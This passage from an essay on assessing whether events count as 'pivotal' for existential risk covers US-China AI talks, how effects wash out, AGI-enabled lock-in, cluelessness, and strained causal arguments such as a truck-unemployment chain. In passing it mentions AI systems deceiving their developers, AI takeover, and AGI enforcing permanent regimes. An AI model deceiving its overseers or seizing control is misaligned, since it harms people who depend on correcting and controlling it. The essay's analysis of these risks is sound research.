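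It isn't clear that the intrusion caused any of this. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, before it happened, and the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The intrusion may have made an incident channel seem more urgent, but events a few months apart may have separate causes. Showing that the intrusion mattered would require evidence from the negotiators, such as a draft agenda from June that didn't mention AI incidents.

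The channel might reduce the risk of war by preventing an accident from turning into a conflict, but it does little to change the incentive to race. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has said that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If enmity is high, that makes China the kind of capable laggard that worries Stafford and colleagues.

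American chip policy could reduce or increase that danger. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, and that China objected. If such restrictions leave China so far behind that it stops trying to win, the race may become safer. If they make China more hostile while it still has a good chance of winning, they may increase the danger more than the dialogue reduces it.

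Three days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when negotiators would settle them. Keeping humans involved might prevent some accidents with weapons, but it doesn't stop either country from racing to build more powerful AI.

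A rough calculation, with invented figures for the uncertain links, shows how the whole sequence could matter even if it has contained no pivotal event so far. Suppose binding limits on AI in both countries would lower existential risk this century from 17% to 8%, the September dialogue raised the chance of such limits from 5% to 10%, and the intrusion raised the chance of the dialogue from 60% to 80%. The dialogue would then lower existential risk by 0.45 percentage points, and the intrusion, through this route, by 0.09 points. If the catastrophe were extinction, a reduction of 0.09 points would save about seven million of the people alive today in expectation, so both events would matter a great deal under the graded test.

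Neither comes close to passing the strict test. The binding limits would pass the lenient version if they lasted and the two governments wouldn't have agreed to them anyway, because they would then remove just over half of the expected loss. By early December, the guardrails had only been announced, and any limits strong enough to pass the test had yet to be negotiated.

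## Whether a difference can last, and whether its direction can be known

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI and then abandoned the limits after ten years, the long-run future might be much the same as if they had never agreed. A pivotal act, in Yudkowsky's sense, must still matter a billion years later, so an assessor has to estimate both how likely an effect is to last and whether it will make the future better or worse.

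### How effects wash out

An effect washes out when the world reaches the state it would have been in without the event. This happens if someone undoes the effect, or if something else would eventually have caused it anyway. Suppose governments have a 1% chance each year of abandoning a treaty, and without the treaty would have had a 4% chance each year of signing a similar one. The difference then has about a 5% chance of disappearing each year, so after 14 years there is about an even chance that the treaty no longer matters.

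If r is the yearly probability that something erases a difference, the chance that it survives for t years is about

e^(−rt)

If an effect has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, its annual chance of ending would have to be less than one in a billion.

Even though extinction can't be reversed, preventing it may not make a lasting difference, because humanity might die out later anyway. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year forever, preventing it today would give humanity another thousand years on average. That would be an enormous good, but it would almost certainly make no difference after a billion years.

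The same is true of lock-in, a state of the world that is very unlikely ever to be reversed. A permanent dictatorship makes a permanent difference only if the world would otherwise have stayed free. If another dictatorship just like it would have taken control twenty years later, preventing the first would gain only twenty years of freedom.

### How long a difference has to last

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tests whether washing out defeats longtermism, the view that we should choose mainly by the effects on the far future. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next thousand years.

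He deliberately makes the second option look weak. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, its chance of surviving them would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^−14. If people stay on Earth, the value of this change is roughly

p × v / r

where p is the change in probability and v is the value that civilisation produces each year. With v at six billion years of healthy life, p × v is only 0.00012. The difference would have to last for about 83 million years to match the public health spending, which means that r would have to be below about 0.000000012 a year.

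The result changes if people settle other stars. Tarsney assumes they start in a thousand years, spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and average 300 million people per star. The volume they can reach grows with the cube of time. If r falls to a tenth of its value, the difference lasts ten times as long and can affect up to a thousand times as many stars, so its value may rise 10,000-fold. The table shows the value of reducing existential risk in each case, with the public health spending counted as 1.

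| Chance per year that something erases the difference | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With space settlement, reducing existential risk is the better option if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one erasing event every 7,400 years. Less cautious figures make this condition easier to meet, even on Earth. If $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to support a hundred times as much value as today, any r below 0.6% a year would be low enough.

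Nobody knows r, and using an average value can badly mislead. If r is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, a difference has about a 50% chance of surviving for 10,000 years, because it will almost certainly survive if the lower rate is right. Putting the average of the two rates into the formula would give a chance of almost zero.

In one of Tarsney's examples, humanity has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling space and, if it does, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is as low as one in a million. These chances are enough to make the risk reduction worth 47 times as much as the public health spending. But nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and the money also has only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. Tarsney accepts that one could reasonably consider it fanatical to base a decision on such small probabilities.

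His model also gives a reason to distinguish between chains by where they end. He expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions or values than for survival, because people can undo a reform, or achieve it later if the first attempt fails. Even when a difference is very persistent, most of its value may arrive long before Yudkowsky's billion years. If r is one in 100,000, 99% of the value in the space settlement model arrives within about a million years.

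### The billion-year objection

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that effects a billion years away shouldn't influence our decisions at all. He thinks we have no justification for expecting anything we can do now to have more than a negligible good effect that far ahead.

Schwitzgebel argues in part that if the universe never ends, raising your hand now sets off changes that will eventually affect other civilisations. Over infinite time, the act will have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, and their sum is undefined. Even a 0.1% chance that the universe is like this makes the expected value of every act undefined. This is a serious problem for expected value, but it doesn't help an assessor distinguish extinction from a trivial event, since it affects both equally. One could avoid the problem by ignoring everything after the stars burn out. Schwitzgebel replies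 that if ignorance justifies a cutoff there, it might also justify a much earlier one.

Schwitzgebel argues that it is easy to invent stories in which a disaster helps the far future. For example, a nuclear war might have a 5% chance of killing everyone but otherwise frighten the survivors into being more careful, lowering the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years would then be 14.0% with the war and 13.3% without it. Schwitzgebel doesn't want a nuclear war, but he thinks we can't show that such stories are less plausible than the usual ones about reducing existential risk.

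This story depends on the survivors staying more careful for 10,000 years. With his figures, the war does more harm than good unless the lesson lasts for over 5,000 years, longer than almost any institution has lasted. The story therefore fails by his own argument about washing out. He could invent other stories, but an assessor can test them the same way.

His remaining argument is that long causal chains are very unlikely to last. For an act today to produce a trillion extra lives after a billion years, a huge number of events in between must all depend on it. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, the chance that it lasts a billion years is less than one in 10^1,000,000. Even if the risk of breaking were only 1% per million years, just 0.004% of such chains would last that long.

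This argument is hard to reject when applied to a change in norms or institutions. Extinction is different, and Schwitzgebel concedes that destroying the Earth could reasonably be expected to make the billion-year future much worse. By the same comparison, engineers who deflected an asteroid that was otherwise certain to destroy the Earth could reasonably be expected to make that future much better. So his argument doesn't apply to every way of preventing extinction, only to those he thinks are available now, which change the risk very slightly.

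Whether even such small probabilities are negligible depends on how large the future could be. Schwitzgebel grants, for the sake of argument, a 1% chance that surviving the next 10,000 years would nearly eliminate existential risk and secure good values. Multiplying this by the 0.004% gives about a four-in-ten-million chance that today's good effects will last a billion years. If 10^30 lives were at stake after that, lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten billion would still be worth about 40 trillion lives in expectation.

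Schwitzgebel would say these figures are far too generous. A single vote has about one chance in ten million of deciding an election with ten million voters, and he thinks an act today must be many orders of magnitude less likely to produce a trillion extra lives a billion years from now. The dispute is therefore partly about whether we can trust such tiny probabilities, and we can't settle that by multiplying them.

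He does support many of the same projects as longtermists, because he thinks their effects over the next thousand years are plausibly good. It makes sense to read Yudkowsky's billion years as requiring a permanent difference, not a forecast that far ahead. An event that prevented extinction this century would still be important even if we could foresee its benefits for only a thousand years.

### How an outcome could become permanent

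These arguments that effects wash out mostly assume that something will keep disrupting whatever people try to preserve. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that this disruption may soon end. History has been unstable so far, but it could still settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot.

Rulers have struggled to control the future because they die, their successors have different values, and institutions drift away from their founders' aims. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could overcome these obstacles. It could preserve a detailed statement of someone's values, and AGI-based institutions could probably pursue those values for millions of years, or plausibly trillions.

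MacAskill describes how a dominant government might do this. It would train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and military. It would store copies of the AGI in several places, so no single accident could destroy them all. As later versions learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that their goals were still the same. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. Rival states could also use AGI to enforce a treaty, provided each could verify that the other's systems would obey it.

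A ruler who lived indefinitely, perhaps as a digital copy, would not need a successor. People might also design their descendants, or alter their own minds, so that certain beliefs never changed. Other developments would remove sources of disruption. Once people had invented nearly everything possible, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power. A world government would have no foreign rivals. And if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first might keep them forever.

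A regime doesn't need all of this at the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use them to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and has a 90% chance of success, the regime has about a 12% chance of lasting ten million years and a 6% chance of lasting more than a billion. If it had the same 90% chance of surviving the first ten years but its yearly risk stayed constant, it would almost certainly be gone within a thousand. To last that long, a regime needs its risk of losing power to keep falling. That might happen if its technology keeps improving, but it hasn't happened for any regime so far.

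The case that lock-in is possible is stronger than the case that it is likely. Nobody has built an AGI that reliably enforces a constitution, and Schwitzgebel thinks a system too rigid to change might fail when it meets an unforeseen problem. MacAskill, who doesn't claim to be certain, estimates that about a third of the expected variation in the future's value will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering people.

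If a lock-in is coming, an ordinary event shortly before it could have permanent effects. A change in public attitudes that has a 1% chance of disappearing each year has a 74% chance of surviving for 30 years but only a 5% chance of surviving for 300. If permanent institutions took shape in 30 years and reflected those attitudes, the change could last as long as the institutions did. The assessor still has to estimate how much the event altered the institutions, because an approaching lock-in doesn't make the paper on self-driving trucks, for example, any more likely to affect a constitution.

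### When the effects could be good or bad

Even a lasting effect is no use to a funder who can't tell whether it is good. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves argues that even helping an old lady across a road changes which people are later born, and that those people go on to affect more and more others. Greaves therefore rejects the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's comparison of remote consequences to ripples on a pond, which soon become too small to matter.

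The actual good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose an act has 100 independent later effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of value. On average, the total will be about eight units above or below zero, and with 10,000 effects it will be about 80. So we can hardly ever know that an act will turn out for the best.

But the unknown effects can still cancel in expectation. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, and so might leaving her to cross alone, and we have no more reason to expect one than the other. Greaves concludes that in such cases, known as simple cluelessness, we can rank acts by the effects we can foresee.

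Her argument relies on the principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities when our evidence favours none of them. James Lenman objects that the principle contradicts itself. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if the options are ten different colours. Greaves replies that some ways of dividing the possibilities are clearly more natural than others. With the old lady, the two possibilities are mirror images, so equal probabilities seem reasonable.

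Complex cluelessness arises when there are systematic reasons to expect an act to do good, systematic reasons to expect it to do harm, and no clear way to weigh them. The opposing arguments about economic growth are an example. We can't treat the two possibilities as symmetric, because they rest on different evidence and assumptions.

Indirect chains tend to be of this kind because they run through broad conditions that affect many things in a regular way. A delay of a few seconds on a road has no general tendency to cause or prevent wars, but a recession may well have one, because it changes military budgets, trade and the popularity of governments. Some of these changes can make war more likely while others make it less likely.

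Longer chains make the direction less certain. By the chain rule, a mistake about one link's sign reverses the sign of the whole effect, and a second mistake reverses it back. If we are confident to degree q about the sign of each of n links, and our mistakes are independent, our confidence in the sign of the whole chain should be

(1 + (2q − 1)^n) / 2

If an event affects the outcome through a chain of four links, and we are 80% confident of the sign of each link independently, we can be about 56% confident of the sign of the overall effect. If we have no idea of the sign of just one link, that confidence falls to 50%, however sure we are of the others.

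*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. The distinction may be a matter of degree. Someone who thought hard enough about the old lady might find systematic effects there too, such as a slight tendency for kindness to spread. But there is much more evidence on both sides about the effects of a recession, and an assessor can't dismiss that evidence by assuming that it balances.

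Even the value of preventing human extinction depends on whether another civilisation would replace ours and how good it would be. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably develop a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he gives about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If those civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less to the long-run future. If they would be much better, preventing it would not be good overall.

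The direction is even harder to judge for an AI takeover, because the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. To call the takeover a long-run disaster, one has to believe that their civilisation would be worse than ours. Most people would believe that, but it is a judgement about the quality of the far future, so someone who considers all such judgements hopeless can't rely on this one either.

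### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Weighing the reasons on both sides is even harder if the assessor hasn't thought of the most important ones, a problem philosophers call unawareness. As Tarsney notes, people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the existential risks that worry us now. An assessor in 1900 who studied the long-run effects of funding physics would probably have left out nuclear weapons.

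In essays published in 2025, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that attempts to do the most good for everyone over all time are undermined by unawareness, meaning that we fail to think of many consequences of our actions and picture others only vaguely. He doesn't think we can assume that the missing consequences cancel out, so he recommends suspending judgement about whether an action is better overall than its alternatives.

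One possible reply is that this would make ordinary life impossible too. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a discussion of a paper that raises a similar problem, points out that complex cluelessness also seems to apply to choices about one's own interests, but still didn't intend to walk into the road outside the hotel without looking. This shows that ignorance doesn't always prevent a sensible choice, but the comparison is weak. Pedestrians have plenty of experience with traffic and soon learn whether they were right, while nobody has any experience of how a recession affects the next ten thousand years.

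Tarsney considers whether a future civilisation might drift between good and bad states. He doubts that its expected value would be very close to zero, because the good and bad possibilities would have to balance almost exactly, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But this argument assumes that we can give each possibility a precise probability. DiGiovanni claims that we often can't, and that the expected value is then indeterminate rather than zero. Tarsney leaves open how the case for longtermism would fare without precise probabilities.

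DiGiovanni's argument is strongest when a project's only justification is its effect on the very long run. A funder who suspends judgement about that effect can still compare projects by how many people they would help in the next few decades, and preventing a pandemic looks excellent by that measure.

### What to do when the sign is unknown

By giving a range of estimates, an assessor can sometimes judge whether an event is pivotal without knowing whether it helps or harms. For example, estimates of how a permanent 1% loss of output would change humanity's chance of survival range from a fall of 0.03 percentage points to a rise of 0.5 percentage points. Every change in that range is far too small to pass the strict test, so the assessor can reject the claim that the loss is pivotal.

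The graded test is stricter, because a funder needs to know whether to cause an event or prevent it. If the range includes zero and nobody can defend one part of it over another, the assessor should suspend the verdict and say which link is responsible for the uncertainty. Reporting the middle of the range as a best guess would hide the fact that the direction of the effect is unknown.

Suspending judgment matters most when the effect could be very large. MacAskill suggests that whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligence arrives may make a lasting difference. An assessor might be confident that such an event would shape the long-run future, yet have no good reason to think one result better than the other. It would be wrong to dismiss the event as unimportant, but calling it a pivotal act would be unjustified.

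Projects with short causal chains have an advantage because fewer links can turn out to have the wrong sign. Suppose a stockpile of protective equipment would raise the chance of survival by between 0.001 and 0.01 percentage points, while a growth programme could change it by anywhere from −0.05 to +0.1 percentage points. The growth programme's range has a higher midpoint, but the midpoint is the right figure only if the possibilities are spread evenly around it, and the assessor has no evidence that they are. A cautious funder would choose the stockpile and accept that this might mean giving up a larger benefit.

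Research into the uncertain link may be better than either. If the growth programme were equally likely to have an effect of −0.05 or +0.1, funding it without further research would be worth 0.025 points in expectation. A study that revealed the sign beforehand would double this to 0.05, because the funder could then fund the programme only if it would help.

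## Recognising a strained argument for relevance

An applicant who can't show whether a project would help or harm humanity's chance of survival can still call it relevant, because hardly anyone can prove that its effect is exactly zero. The argument is strained when the applicant relies on this to defend a favoured project through a chain of effects too weak to matter. Such arguments are hard to recognise because each step in the chain may well be possible.

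### How these arguments arise

Many strained arguments for relevance are made after something turns out to matter less than people hoped. Suppose researchers build a tool for inspecting AI systems and hope it will reveal when a system is deceiving its developers, but it works only on small, harmless systems. Someone then argues that the tool could make the public trust AI companies more, which would make it easier for governments to cooperate on safety. The original claim was specific enough to fail a test, but no experiment on the tool could refute the new one, because thousands of other things also affect public trust.

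Arbital guards the definition of a pivotal act because people are tempted to rescue a project in this way, but those who give in to the temptation aren't necessarily dishonest. Someone who has spent years on a subject knows many ways it connects to the rest of the world, and probably hasn't looked as hard for reasons to think those connections are weak.

Research funding makes the temptation stronger. Yudkowsky describes a bait-and-switch in which the bait is an event with enormous direct effects, such as an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, which makes "AI safety" sound important enough to fund. The switch is to research that adds a little to a large pool. Besides the paper on self-driving trucks, the examples on Arbital include one on who is legally liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. Both papers are much easier to finish than research on how to make an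 AI safe when it is smarter than its makers.

A fund's money can shift away from the danger it was meant to address without anyone noticing if reviewers treat relevance as a yes-or-no question. Suppose the fund receives 100 proposals. Ten deal directly with the danger, and the other 90 can all claim some relevance. The reviewers then have to choose on other grounds, such as clear methods and the likelihood of finishing on time. The ten direct proposals are difficult and will probably do badly by these standards, so most of the money will go to topics that universities would have supported anyway, even though every grant followed the rules. Asking reviewers to estimate the size of each project's effect, even roughly, would make this less likely.

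### Suspicious convergence

Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, imagines Oliver arguing that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she mainly wants to improve human welfare. Oliver then says that donating to the opera is best for that too. Lewis finds this suspicious, because the best way to achieve one goal is rarely the best way to achieve another.

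This holds even when the goals are related. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the fastest runner is unlikely to be the best thrower. Elite athletes train for one event at the expense of others, and among the many people who run almost as fast, some will have other qualities that make them better at throwing.

Suppose 1,000 projects each have one score for scholarly value and another for reducing existential risk. Both scores follow a bell curve, and their correlation is 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The project with the most scholarly value has about a 4% chance of also being the best at reducing existential risk. That is far more than the 0.1% chance if the scores were unrelated, but the claim that it is best at both is still probably false.

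An advocate making the claim does little to change this. If 30% of advocates would say it about their favourite project whatever the facts, and the rest would say it only if it were true, an advocate who says it has about a 12% chance of being right.

Lewis acknowledges that convergence is less surprising if there are few options or the two goals are closely related. A weaker claim also needs less defence. The applicant with the truck paper could plausibly say that it was good economics and might be slightly useful for AI safety, but the funder would still have to judge how useful it might be.

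Oliver's bias doesn't show that his conclusion is false, and Lewis thinks Eleanor should usually keep discussing his arguments but give them somewhat less weight. Accusing him of bias is unlikely to help, since he can easily accuse her in return. A reader who ran Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give to effective charities, added that people who work on a cause are often expected to defend it in debates. Others may then think they are rationalising when they are playing a role they agreed to.

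### Checking the argument

An assessor can avoid most of this trouble by examining the argument instead of the person making it. Even when the question is whether the advocate reached the conclusion before building the chain, the project itself can provide evidence. If the advocate has found a new purpose for the project but hasn't changed the project to suit it, the purpose was probably an afterthought. Lewis makes this point about people who defend animal charities by their effects on the far future. If those effects were the main reason, we would expect them to favour different charities from the ones that help animals most today, yet they usually recommend the same ones.

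The truck paper has the same problem. Someone who set out to reduce hostility between the United States and China by studying unemployment would have compared many kinds of job loss. They might have chosen workers in China's export factories, whose unemployment seems more likely to affect relations between the two governments. An applicant who had made that comparison could explain why they chose American truckers instead.

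Another test is to replace the first event with something absurd and see whether the rest of the argument still works. Arbital mentions the arguments that Google Maps could help researchers drive to work faster, and that someone could use a rock to smash the casing of a hostile superintelligence. If an argument works as well for a map as for the project, the project's defenders have to show that its effect is much larger than the map's. Other arguments fail as soon as the first event is replaced. For instance, a bank failure couldn't replace the brain scan in an argument that the scan leads to a dangerous AI.

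If the chain of effects passes through a pool with many inputs, the assessor should estimate how much of the pool the project supplies. Suppose a foundation wants to sponsor a school mathematics contest because some contestants may become alignment researchers. If the contest persuades 20 more pupils to study mathematics at university, and one mathematics graduate in 1,000 goes into alignment, it adds 0.02 researchers, so the foundation would have to sponsor 50 such contests to gain one. But a few inputs to a pool can be very large. Although many things affect the world's supply of computing power, a fire that destroyed the factories making most of the advanced AI chips would greatly reduce it.

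The assessor should also try to build an equally plausible causal chain to the opposite result. Someone might argue that student exchanges between the United States and China reduce existential risk because they make the two countries friendlier, which makes an AI race easier to stop. But students also take technical knowledge home, which could narrow the gap between the two countries and make them compete harder. If nobody can tell which effect is larger, the first chain alone doesn't show that the exchanges reduce existential risk.

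Even if the chain of effects is sound, a more direct way to reach the same end may be better. Instead of funding the contest, the foundation could fund a fellowship that trains mathematicians in alignment research. If the fellowship added two researchers at the same cost, it would do 100 times as much as the contest. Lewis compares choosing a charity by an indirect measure to picking a relay team by how far its members can throw. He accepts that an indirect measure can be better when direct effects are very hard to estimate. In that case, the advocate still has to explain why this measure is better than the others.

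### The truck-driver chain in numbers

The argument for the truck paper has five events, from mass unemployment among truck drivers to an existential catastrophe, so it has four links. By the chain rule, the effect of the whole chain is the product of the effects of the four links. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

| Link | All links at 0.2 | First link reduced |
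|---|---|---|
| Unemployed truckers to slower world growth | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Slower growth to hostility between countries | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hostility to an AI race that nobody can stop | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Such a race to existential catastrophe | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Effect of the whole chain | 0.16 percentage points | 0.008 percentage points |

In the first column of figures, each event makes the next substantially more likely, yet the first event raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.2 percentage points. The second column accounts for truck drivers' small part in world growth. It also avoids the multiple stage fallacy, because each figure is a change in probability rather than the chance that a stage happens.

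Aurora, an American company, launched a commercial driverless trucking service in 2025. By the end of June 2026, its trucks had covered nearly 440,000 miles without a driver, according to Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that in October the company expected to have 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of the year, and that it has said it expects to have 30,000 by 2030.

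Few drivers seem to have lost their jobs to these trucks so far. US truck transportation employed about 1,473,100 people in September 2026, 0.1% more than a year earlier (Guthrie, 2026, *Transportation unemployment rates up slightly in September*). The industry lost 125,200 jobs between January 2023 and January 2026, based on figures in FreightWaves' *Annual employment report revision shows huge decline in truck transportation jobs*, but about three-quarters of those jobs had gone by January 2025, before Aurora's service began.

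Other causes better explain what is happening to drivers now. Land Line's *Spot rates up, trucking jobs flat* (2026) attributes the shortage of trucking capacity to record diesel prices and stricter enforcement of rules on licences and English. The new licence restrictions may remove up to 200,000 drivers, while Aurora expects to have about 200 trucks running by the end of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* projects that jobs driving heavy trucks will grow by 4% between 2024 and 2034, though such a projection could easily miss a sudden change in technology.

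Even rapid growth in driverless trucks might not cause mass layoffs. Suppose Aurora meets its target for 2030 and each truck does the work of two drivers. Its trucks would then replace about 60,000 drivers in four years, or 15,000 a year. The United States has about 650,000 long-haul drivers, based on the share that *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking* (Waschik, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) projects will lose their jobs in the worst year. At the usual rate for truck drivers, 10.5% a year, about 68,000 of them would leave the occupation annually. Companies could therefore make most of the reduction by not replacing those who leave.

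The best estimates of the wider effect suggest that the applicant has the first link the wrong way round. In *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy*, Taylor and Waschik (2022) simulated the American economy with and without driverless long-haul trucks. They estimated that the trucks would make the economy 0.35% to 0.40% larger by 2050, even after the cost of converting the fleet. In the simulations, layoffs occurred only if companies adopted the technology fast, and then for five years at no more than 10,000 a year. In the earlier study for the US Department of Transportation, Waschik and colleagues found that total employment would rise. Although driverless trucks would put truckers out of work, they would slightly speed up growth because cheaper freight helps almost every other industry.

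These results depend on the simulation's optimistic assumptions that wages and prices adjust and people find other work, which make a long slump unlikely from the start. Waschik and colleagues discuss a much more pessimistic estimate, in which automated driving of all kinds eliminates 1.3 to 2.3 million jobs over 30 years and raises unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points for several years. Taylor and Waschik cite a study of industrial robots between 1990 and 2007, which found that employment and wages fell in the affected industries, with no offsetting gains elsewhere.

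Even on pessimistic assumptions, the first link is very weak. Waschik and colleagues cite an estimate that 294,000 long-haul jobs are most vulnerable to automation. If all of those drivers lost their jobs and produced nothing for a year, the loss would be about $17 billion, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024 median pay of $57,440. That is less than 0.02% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. A slump that cut world output by 2% would be over a hundred times as large. The figure of 0.01 is therefore generous to the applicant, especially since the driverless trucks would still deliver the freight.

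This link matters most. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.2 would multiply the total by 20, while raising any other link from 0.2 to 1 would multiply it by only five. Even if the other three links were certain, the chain would add only one percentage point to the risk. An applicant trying to save the argument should therefore focus on truckers and world growth rather than the dangers of an AI race. The next link is also doubtful, since several studies have found that growth, not slowdown, makes wars more likely.

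Unemployed truckers could even make a race easier to stop. Land Line reports that the association representing independent drivers opposed a federal exemption that makes driverless trucks easier to run. The drivers lost, but if workers in many other occupations joined them, governments might face pressure to restrict AI. This chain of events doesn't depend on slower growth or hostility between countries, and it seems at least as plausible as the applicant's.

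The paper clearly fails the strict test. If existential risk this century is about 17%, as Ord estimates, a good event must remove about 8.5 percentage points to pass even the lenient version. Preventing all of the truckers' unemployment would remove about a fiftieth of that if every link is set at 0.2, and about a thousandth if the first link is reduced.

Under the graded test, preventing all of the unemployment would save 640,000 of the people alive today in expectation, because it would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.008 percentage points. But the applicant proposes only to write a paper about the unemployment. If the paper had one chance in 10,000 of preventing it, the expected gain would fall to 64 lives. Both estimates also depend on three invented link effects and on an assumption about direction that the evidence doesn't support.

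The funder also has better ways to spend the money. On the same figures, lowering the chance of an unstoppable race by 0.04 percentage points would reduce existential risk as much as preventing all of the truckers' unemployment. A modest project on verifying agreements between the United States and China might do that, and it would be easier to argue that such a project lowers risk rather than raises it. The funder should therefore suspend judgement on whether the truck paper would reduce existential risk, and decline to pay for it from a budget meant for that purpose.

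### Near-term AI as a risk factor

The applicant would have a better case if he left out world growth and argued from AI's more direct effects. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI systems already in use, or likely within a decade, can make existential catastrophe more likely even if nobody builds AGI.

They describe several ways this could happen. Social media algorithms can spread false claims, and people who believe those claims may refuse vaccines or ignore a quarantine during a pandemic. Competition over AI can take money and attention away from other dangers, and can make countries more hostile, leading them to develop or use nuclear or biological weapons. Facial recognition cameras make it easier for a government to watch its citizens and could help a repressive regime become permanent. A malicious group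 might also use AI to design a deadly virus.

Some of these chains do well on the checks. The chain from surveillance is short because a permanent repressive regime would itself be an existential catastrophe, and a bad harvest couldn't play the same role as surveillance. Many things affect public trust, but a handful of companies decide what billions of people see, so one change to a popular algorithm could affect trust much more than most other inputs do.

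The argument about the climate is less convincing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model released 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. People release roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so that model added less than one part in 100 million to a year's emissions. Companies now train much larger models, and the technology industry as a whole produced at least 3% of greenhouse gas emissions in 2020, which is a more serious contribution. But the argument linking a single model to a climate catastrophe is as strained as the one that starts with truckers.

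Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that AI's effect on relations between countries deserves the most research, because it bears on five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. They are less concerned about surveillance, which bears on only one. They call such comparisons speculative. Counting dangers can mislead, since an effect that added 0.01 percentage points to each of five dangers would add 0.05 points, while one that added a full point to a single danger would matter 20 times as much. They also largely set aside the ways AI could help, such as detecting cyberattacks, so they show how AI could raise existential risk but not whether it does on balance.

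A rough calculation suggests that the argument about relations between countries is still much stronger than the one about truckers. Ord guesses that great-power war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points of existential risk. If competition over AI caused a tenth of that, it would add 0.17 points, about 20 times the corrected figure for the truck chain. The tenth is invented, but it isn't absurd, because AI is one of the main things the United States and China compete over. Ending that competition would fail the strict test if removing those 0.17 points were its only effect, but a funder using the graded test should take it seriously.

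Later work by Kasirzadeh gives the applicant some further support, because it includes workers displaced by automation among the social harms that could build up into a catastrophe. But truckers would be a tiny part of the job losses in her scenario. The truck paper would be more relevant if governments could learn from it how to handle much larger losses later. To make that case, the applicant would need to show that lessons from trucking apply to other occupations, and that governments wouldn't learn them anyway from the first office workers to lose their jobs.

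*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them, since governments have to regulate for both. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks concern about one kind of risk must take attention away from the other. A rule that made AI companies report serious accidents, for instance, could protect the public now and give warning of worse dangers. But a funder with a limited budget still has to compare projects, and two problems that need the same regulator may differ greatly in how much they affect human survival.

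### The cost of guarding too hard

A funder who has read many strained arguments may start to reject any argument with several steps, including some that describe real dangers. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. A reviewer might have dismissed a proposal to study spray cans in order to protect life on Earth as far-fetched.

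The checks would have supported Molina and Rowland. The gases they studied were stable enough to rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight broke them apart and released chlorine that destroys ozone. The argument had several steps, but each was strong and could be tested by scientists. It would not have worked with a bank failure in place of the gases. The gases were also a large source of chlorine in the stratosphere, not one of thousands of small ones.

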